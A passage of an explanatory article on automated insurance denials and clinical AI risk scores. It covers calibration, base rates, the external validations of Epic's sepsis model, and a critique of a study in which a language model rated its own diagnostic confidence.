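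Cigna's PxDx system shows that a human signature can become a formality even without a learned model. PxDx checked whether the procedure on a claim matched a diagnosis for which Cigna's rules allowed payment. If it didn't, the system passed the claim to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The lawsuit over PxDx alleges that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

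Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If doctors spent five minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for those two months. If an insurer promises individual review but employs only enough doctors for a small fraction of that work, it has effectively let the system decide.

Cigna said that PxDx sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. That timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict. A PxDx denial leads to a dispute over a bill, while stopping payment for a nursing facility can end a patient's stay. But a patient who has received one unexpected bill may hesitate before having another test.

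The case is little evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, because PxDx applied written rules that a doctor could in principle check a claim against. Many of the denials may have been correct under those rules. But the case shows that requiring a doctor's approval doesn't guarantee that the doctor considers the patient, and replacing PxDx with a learned model wouldn't solve that problem.

### Rules on individual assessment

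Under a 2023 rule from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which applied to coverage from 2024, Medicare Advantage plans must judge medical necessity using the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and physicians' recommendations. In guidance from February 2024, CMS said a plan could use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Before a plan denies coverage on medical grounds, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the proposed denial.

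California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar rules for state-regulated insurers. Their software must take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and cannot base a decision solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

Maryland and Nebraska followed in 2025 with laws restricting insurers' use of AI in these decisions. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas goes further and bars the organisations that review care for insurers from using automated systems to make denials, even in part.

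Rules against relying "solely" on software have the same weakness as Bamboo Health's warning about opioid scores, because a reviewer who follows the estimate can usually add a second reason. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so California's law would probably not help a patient in Lokken's position.

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, has historically required advance approval for few services. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of advance approval through WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. In six states, technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision to refuse a request. But it also pays the companies a share of the savings from care they help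 to avoid, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests. CMS adjusts the payments based on quality measures, and providers can resubmit requests.

### Does required human review change outcomes?

Successful appeals show that human review can change outcomes, but they don't prove that the first reviewer adds much. In an appeal, someone asks the insurer to look again and often supplies new documents. A clinician approving a long list of proposed denials may have no new information and no time to look for it. Cigna's doctors reportedly met a requirement for human approval without opening patients' files.

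UnitedHealth's rule is that coordinators can approve care but only physicians can deny it. This is sensible in principle, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without needed treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. How much the rule protects patients depends on how often physicians disagree with a proposed denial and whether they are right when they do. It also depends on the share of cases that coordinators refer to physicians, since a target for length of stay could encourage them to refer more.

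WISeR could provide better evidence. CMS can compare denials and patients' health in the six states with those elsewhere, but that would measure the effect of the whole programme. CMS would also need a blind second review of a sample of cases to find out what the clinicians contribute.

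## What does a confidence score mean, and what makes it trustworthy?

A doctor with little time may use the confidence score to decide how closely to check a tool's output, accepting "pneumonia, 95%" but opening the scan if the score is 55%. This is sensible as long as about 95% of the cases scored 95% really are pneumonia. Many scores on clinical screens don't have that meaning, and those that do can lose it when the tool moves to another hospital.

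### Four kinds of score

The most useful kind of score is an estimated probability of disease. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Even a probability can be ambiguous if the screen doesn't explain it. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) describes a sleep apnoea calculator that showed one patient's result as 30.9%. This could be a probability of disease, meaning that 31% of similar patients have the condition, but it could also mean that the patient has it on 31% of nights or for 31% of the time they are asleep.

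A neural network, the kind of model behind most image tools, produces another kind of score. It gives each possible label a raw number *z* and then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

share for one label = e^*z* for that label / sum of e^*z* over all labels

Suppose the network's raw numbers for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into 67%, 24% and 9%. If the raw numbers double, pneumonia rises to 87%, although the order stays the same. The percentages add up to 100% even if the patient has none of the three diseases.

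The largest share of probability that a network gives to any label often serves as its confidence, meaning the chance that this label is right. This differs from the chance of disease, because a network can be 90% confident that a scan is normal. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that training can push this confidence too high. A network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more certain. In one of their networks, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Because they studied the networks of 2017, their finding is a reason to test newer ones but doesn't show that those are overconfident.

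A language model can also write a percentage about its own answer. It produces "I am 90% sure" the way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words, so nothing guarantees that 90% of such answers are right. The number may still be informative, but finding out requires checking how often the answers are right. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, at the same confidence, language models tended to be right more often about well-known subjects than obscure ones. If medicine follows this pattern, the scores would be least reliable for rare diseases, where a doctor may most want help.

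Some scores, such as NarxCare's opioid scores, are composite indices, which combine several measurements into a number that isn't a probability. An index can rank patients well, but a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean an 80% risk. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use or publicly available. Of the 96 that showed a number, 71 showed a probability, and the rest, about a quarter, showed something else.

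| What the screen shows | What 80% or 80 refers to |
|---|---|
| Estimated probability of disease | 80 in 100 such patients should have the disease |
| Network's normalised output | The chosen label's share of the total, often read as its chance of being right |
| Language model's own percentage | Text that may or may not match how often it is right |
| Composite index | A position on the maker's scale |

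People who build these tools can also confuse confidence scores with confidence intervals. In *The hidden dangers of AI confidence scores in healthcare*, Smith-Elion explains why he leaves such scores out of the products he designs for the health data company Arcadia. He says the scores usually come from a confidence interval, but a confidence interval is a range showing how precisely researchers have estimated a quantity, not the chance that an answer is right.

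### Calibration and discrimination

A probability score is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

P(condition given score *p*) = *p*

Among patients scored 10%, 10 in 100 should have the condition, as should 80 in 100 of those scored 80%. Similarly, when a network assigns labels with 80% confidence, 80 in 100 of those labels should be right.

Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well the score ranks patients. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

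A tool can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. If 5% of patients are ill and a tool gives everyone a score of 5%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reverse with a hypothetical in which all of ADNEX's probabilities are divided by 100. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would get a score below 1%.

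Calibration affects who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data from 2 million UK patients, QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a score of at least 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who compared only the AUROCs would slightly prefer NICE Framingham, even though it would select nearly twice as many of these men for treatment.

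### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers group patients by score and count how many in each group have the condition. Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 patients:

| Score | Patients | Patients with the condition | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the tool is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the left point is above the diagonal and the right point is below it, because the scores are too extreme at both ends.

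This problem would not show up in the simplest numerical check, which compares the average score with the share of patients who have the condition. The average score is 50%, and 500 of the 1,000 patients have the condition.

The calibration intercept and slope give more detail. They use odds, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 80% is odds of 4, and 90% is odds of 9. Researchers take logarithms of the odds and fit a line:

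log odds of the condition = intercept + slope × log odds of the score

The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. In the example, the intercept is 0 and the log odds are 2.20 for a score of 90% and 1.39 for the observed 80%, so the slope is 1.39 / 2.20, or 0.63. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. Researchers usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, and a negative value then means the scores are too high on average.

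The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the number of patients:

0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 percentage points

The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for the rest. Lower is better, and the tool in the example gets 0.186. Correcting its scores to 20%, 50% and 80% would lower this only to 0.178, because most of the total comes from not knowing which patients within each group are ill. A Brier score alone therefore can't show whether a tool is calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a tool with a Brier score of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

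The Brier score also depends on the base rate. A tool that predicts the base rate *b* for every patient scores *b* × (1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half the patients are ill but only 0.0475 when 5% are. So a maker can report an impressively low Brier score for a rare disease even if the tool can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

Small samples make all these measures unreliable. If ten patients each have a perfectly calibrated score of 80%, six or fewer of them will be ill about one time in eight. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. The expected calibration error also changes with how researchers group the scores, which is one reason their 2024 paper recommends the full diagram, with confidence intervals, over a single number.

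That paper tests ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. The AUROC was 0.91 and the slope was 0.93, both good results. But the model's probabilities added up to only about 353 cancers, so the actual number was 23% higher. The intercept was 0.81, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.25. With that correction, a predicted 10% chance of cancer becomes about 20%.

The error is serious because clinicians often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. Even so, using ADNEX gave a better balance between missed cancers and unnecessary operations than giving extensive surgery to all the women or to none. A poorly calibrated tool can still be useful, but doctors can't assume its percentages are accurate.

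### How the base rate changes a score

The same result can mean different things in two clinics, even if the tool detects the disease equally well in both. Suppose the tool flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity), and each clinic tests 1,000 patients.

| | Half the patients are ill | 5% of the patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 50 |
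| Correct positives | 450 | 45 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positives that are right | 450 / 500 = 90% | 45 / 140 = 32% |

A tool developed in the first clinic could truthfully label its positive results "90%". In the second clinic, about two in three patients given that label would be healthy. The test itself is no worse, but the second clinic has many more healthy people for it to flag by mistake.

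*AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives an example involving atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. If 8.4% of the people tested have the condition, a test with 79% sensitivity and 79.5% specificity would produce 254 positives per 1,000 people, and only 66 of those would be correct.

Tools for rarer conditions need much higher specificity, meaning they must correctly clear a larger share of normal cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to find early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet lining. The test had 100 normal images for each abnormal one, the ratio the organisers expect in routine check-ups. Several of the 11 teams' systems ranked the images well, but when the systems were set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, most of them raised more false alarms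 than correct ones. A system that caught 90% of abnormal images and cleared 90% of normal ones would raise about 11 false alarms for each correct one. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to clear about 99.1% of normal images.

Odds can be used to correct a score for a new base rate. A positive result multiplies the patient's odds of being ill by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in the example. Where half the patients are ill, the odds before the test are 1, so a positive result raises them to 9, a probability of 90%. Where 5% are ill, the odds rise from 1/19 to 9/19, a probability of 32%.

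The same reasoning works for a score that already has the old base rate built in:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

The new probability is the new odds divided by 1 plus the new odds. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% divides the odds of every score by 19.

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |
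| 99% | 84% |

If the second clinic kept an alert threshold of 50%, the tool would send alerts for patients whose real risk was as low as 5%. The AUROC would not detect the problem, because the correction doesn't change the order of the patients. A calibration check would detect it, giving a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.94 (−ln 19).

The correction relies on two assumptions. The first is that someone knows the new base rate. A score of 90% is corrected to 32% if that rate is 5%, but to 50% if it is 10%. The second is that the disease looks the same in both places and differs only in how common it is. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, one form of data shift. The second assumption would fail if a specialist hospital mostly saw large tumours and a local clinic mostly saw small ones, because the tool would then detect a smaller share of the clinic's cancers.

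*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing base rates across 30 medical image tasks. Calibration generally got worse as the base rates moved further from those in the development data. Adjusting for the new rates kept the calibration error close to zero, even when one class was ten times as common as another. But the study created the new settings by resampling images from the same collections, so the disease looked the same in each setting. A real move between hospitals could be harder to correct for.

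### When a score is right only on average

A tool can pass every calibration check above and still give most of its patients the wrong risk. Suppose 200 patients have a score of 80%. Half of them are over 70, and 95 of these 100 have the condition. Of the younger 100, only 65 have it. In total, 160 of the 200 are ill, which is 80%, so the point falls on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and the calibration error is zero. But the score is 15 points too low for the older patients and 15 points too high for the younger ones. If doctors treat anyone who scores at least 70%, they will treat all the younger patients, even though that group's actual risk is 65%.

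Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the loss from such differences grouping loss. In their starker example, a calibrated score of 60% for cancer covers one group where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. Sokol and colleagues' two patients, one deteriorating and one recovering, show the same problem because they have identical scores but different risks.

Researchers can look for these errors by checking calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity or type of hospital. A stricter standard called multicalibration requires calibration in every group that an algorithm can efficiently identify. But if each group needs 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it, checking ten groups would take 4,000 patients. No amount of data can guarantee that a score is right for one particular person, so a doctor with relevant information that the model lacks has good reason to depart even from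 a well-calibrated score.

### Checking against something outside the model

An external baseline is a standard from outside the model and its development data, such as local patients' later outcomes, an existing risk score, or the judgement of clinicians working without the tool. Outcomes show whether the probabilities are right. Comparing the tool with the other two shows whether it adds anything to what the hospital already has.

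Developers usually begin with internal validation, testing the model on patients from the same population they used to build it. This can show that a model has memorised its training data, but not that its scores will be too high or too low elsewhere, because the test patients have the same base rate as the development patients. Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019 that the average prediction will match the event rate in such a test.

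Internal test data can also share misleading patterns with the training data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on images the developers had held back from training. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network had apparently learned a lot from how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures, and the held-back images contained the same clues.

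A language model's statements about its own reliability can't replace an outside check. If a model rates an answer at 90% and repeats the rating when a doctor asks whether it is sure, the second reply comes from the same model and may contain the same error. Someone would also need to check any explanation it gives for the rating.

External validation tests a model on patients from places or times that the developers did not use. Van Calster and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that one such test shows only how the model performed in one place at one time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. If nothing else differed, a score of 50% that was correct at the cancer centres would, by the odds formula, mean about a 24% chance of malignancy at the others. A hospital therefore needs evidence from patients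 like its own, and needs to repeat the check as those patients and their treatment change.

An external baseline is only as accurate as its record of who was ill. The same paper cites an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. If a hospital checks the tool against one radiologist's opinion, some of the tool's apparent errors may be the radiologist's mistakes.

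### When the score changes the outcome

Later outcomes seem to be the best baseline for judging a score, but they become harder to interpret once doctors act on it. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. It sends an alert, doctors treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk, so only 20 deteriorate. The score now looks twice as high as it should be. If the developer lowers it to 20% to match, doctors may stop treating similar patients, and 40 in 100 would then deteriorate.

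The opposite error can occur when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least 10%. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the developer retrains the model on such cases, its predictions for similar patients become even worse.

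*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful tool can even appear to improve. The paper describes a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, but now gives it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, while the treatment works better on fast-growing ones. With made-up survival figures for 100 patients of each type, the results might be:

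| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of a score that ranks slow-growing tumours higher | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Because of the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A calibration check would at least show that something had changed, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients whose survival rate is now 20%.

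But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration doesn't show that a tool is helping. In the simplified setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because if acting on its predictions had changed patients' outcomes, the predictions would no longer match those outcomes. A hospital that reports perfect calibration every year may therefore have a tool that makes no difference to its patients.

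The cleanest evidence would come from patients whose treatment did not depend on the score. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* recommends that models that predict progression without treatment ideally be developed and validated in untreated patients, but notes that doctors usually choose treatment partly by the risk they perceive. A hospital can get closer to this evidence by recording scores for a time without showing them to clinicians. Once clinicians treat every patient above the threshold and nobody below it, the hospital can no longer see how high-scoring patients would have done without treatment, or low-scoring patients with it.

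## How well do these scores hold up outside the developer's data?

Clinical scores often do worse in other hospitals than in the developer's own tests. The best-known case is a sepsis score from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to many US hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a revised one in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. The revised version ranks patients much better than the first, but doctors still can't read its scores as the percentage chance of sepsis. The evidence is much weaker for language models that rate their own confidence.

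### The first Epic sepsis model

The first version scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*, Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explained the score as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. His hospital used an alert threshold of 6.

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays, including 2,552 (7%) with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing and below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation.

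At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis during the rest of their stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That figure covers a longer period than six hours, so it doesn't directly show whether a score of 6 meant a 6% chance of sepsis. The researchers tested calibration separately and judged it poor.

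Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had seen that number as a weakness because it was only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model produced about 6,900 alerts in total, so staff would have had to respond to roughly 38 for each of these patients.

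A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and would then have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it covers every possible threshold. Tuning the model itself could have helped, but Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's coefficients as static, so a hospital could probably adjust little besides the threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions some evidence in Epic's favor, a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A warning system could save lives even if it is mediocre at ranking patients by risk, for example by making staff think of sepsis more often.

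Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

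A model trained the way Epic's was can do well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* reports that a later Michigan study tested this and found the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatments or tests. If the score rises because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, it adds no independent evidence, but it may seem to confirm that doctor's suspicion to a colleague who treats it as a second opinion.

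The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one study. The two lowest came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12% of patients. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) also reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. When COVID-19 arrived, the number of alerts at 24 hospitals jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients, an example of data shift.

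Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's tools. For the five tools with more than one study, they pooled the results and compared them with the company's own figures:

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
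| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index held up well, so a large drop is not inevitable. Some of the other drops may be due to harder tests. The end-of-life index had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73 in two studies that included only cancer patients. In the third study, which covered more than 215,000 older adults, its AUROC was 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

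### The revised model

The revised version of Epic's sepsis model uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems that had all retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own tests of the revised version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's.

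Two other groups tested the revised version in Boston-area hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, evaluates the standard version at three hospitals.

| Test | Version | Hospital visits | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
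|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Revised, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, standard | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised version catches far more sepsis cases, but most of its alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was an excellent 0.92, yet only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. An alert is therefore a good reason to examine a patient again, but if staff started treatment on every alert, they would treat four patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

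The AUROCs are also calculated from many easy cases. In about two-thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Distinguishing a patient with a sprained ankle from one with sepsis raises the AUROC but doesn't help a doctor much. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

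Wong and colleagues' figures leave out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The tool caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

Clinicians in Wong and colleagues' study also saw the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis, so some alerts could have been counted as correct only because doctors acted on them. The sepsis rate didn't change noticeably after the new model arrived, so a large effect is unlikely. The two Boston studies avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

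Tuttle and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such tests. Most studies judge the model once per hospital stay. The researchers' version of this method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. But a doctor looking at a score doesn't know whether sepsis will begin within the next eight hours. When the researchers instead tested at each hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of positive predictions were right.

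Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one goes off, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53, which is close to guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence later alerts that would come just before sepsis begins.

Other results suggest the drop is not always so steep. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 when they judged individual scores over the next eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over the next 12. Their hospitals had adapted the model to local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues' had not, and the three studies calculated their averages differently. A hospital should therefore check how each test counted the scores before comparing AUROCs.

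### What a score of 30 means

In the first version, a score of 30 was supposed to mean a 30% chance of sepsis within six hours. The revised version's scores also run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and Tuttle and colleagues give a similar warning. A nurse who learned the old scale could easily misread the new one.

Dutta and colleagues also measured how far the scores would be from patients' actual risk if read as percentages. The average gap, or expected calibration error, was 5 percentage points under one common definition of sepsis, which is large given that only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis.

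Together, the two figures show that many of the scores were too high. A score can't go below zero, so scores that are too low can contribute no more to the average gap than the share of patients who have the condition:

contribution of scores that are too high ≥ average gap − share with sepsis

With a gap of 5 points and sepsis in 2.9% of patients, scores that were too high accounted for at least 2.1 points of the gap. Under the definition that Medicare's quality measure uses, only 1.2% of patients had sepsis and the gap was 7 points, so they accounted for at least 5.8 points.

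The choice of definition matters for any sepsis score, including one presented as a probability. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A score that was right on average for the first definition would be about two and a half times too high for the third. A maker who says a sepsis score is calibrated therefore has to say which definition it used.

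The same score can also warrant different responses at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and still treated 20 as a low score would ignore many patients whom the Michigan threshold is meant to catch.

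Within one hospital system, a score can mean different things for patients of different ages. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for everyone. The model flagged about a third of patients over 69 without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of patients under 34 without sepsis. Among flagged patients, 14% of the older group and 23% of the younger group had sepsis, although the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases in all.

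The revised score can still be useful. Dutta and colleagues found that, over a range of thresholds, acting on it could give a better balance of benefits and false alarms than treating every patient or none. But hospitals have to choose those thresholds from their own results, because they cannot read the likelihood of sepsis from the number on the screen.

### A language model that rates its own confidence

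*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a language model's diagnoses were overridden, but a formula determined the overrides, and no clinician accepted or rejected any diagnosis. The override rate was 1.7% for diagnoses with a stated confidence of 90% to 99%, and 99.3% for those at 70% to 79%. These rates don't show whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

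The study used 6,689 cardiovascular cases from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Qwen 2.5, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, proposed a diagnosis for each case. It also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself, which the paper calls transparency. The researchers then calculated a total for each diagnosis:

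total = (confidence weight × confidence) + (similarity weight × similarity) + (length weight × length score)

Similarity measures how closely the wording of the diagnosis matches the one doctors had recorded. The length score is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. If the total falls below a threshold, the formula overrides the diagnosis. The weights and the threshold depend on the model's rating of its own transparency.

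The formula can accept a diagnosis that looks nothing like the recorded one. For example, it could do so when confidence is 0.9 after conversion to the formula's scale, similarity is 0.1, the lowest value the researchers allow, and the length score is 1.

| Transparency rating | Weights for confidence, similarity and length | Total | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68 | 0.55 | Accept |
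| Moderate | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.54 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.67 | 0.65 | Accept |
| Low | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.36 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.51 | 0.70 | Override |

The model's self-rating was high or moderate in 98% of the cases, so in almost every case a confident diagnosis of a suitable length could pass even if it barely resembled what the doctors had recorded. With a high rating, even a confidence of 0.64 would be enough to pass.

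The formula also explains most of the link between confidence and overrides. Confidence has the largest weight whenever the transparency rating is high or moderate, so diagnoses with higher confidence pass more often whether or not they are correct. The same link would appear if the confidence ratings were random.

Yu and colleagues' main result is that overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29%. They achieved this by repeatedly adjusting the formula's settings, and left the language model as Alibaba had released it. Setting every threshold to zero would have cut overrides to 0% without improving any diagnoses. The researchers say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides during tuning, which is sensible, but the override rate doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses were still accepted.

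The paper nevertheless describes the 1.7% figure as "near-complete clinical acceptance" and attributes high override rates to sceptical clinicians. A hospital manager who read only the abstract might conclude that doctors had tried the system and trusted it.

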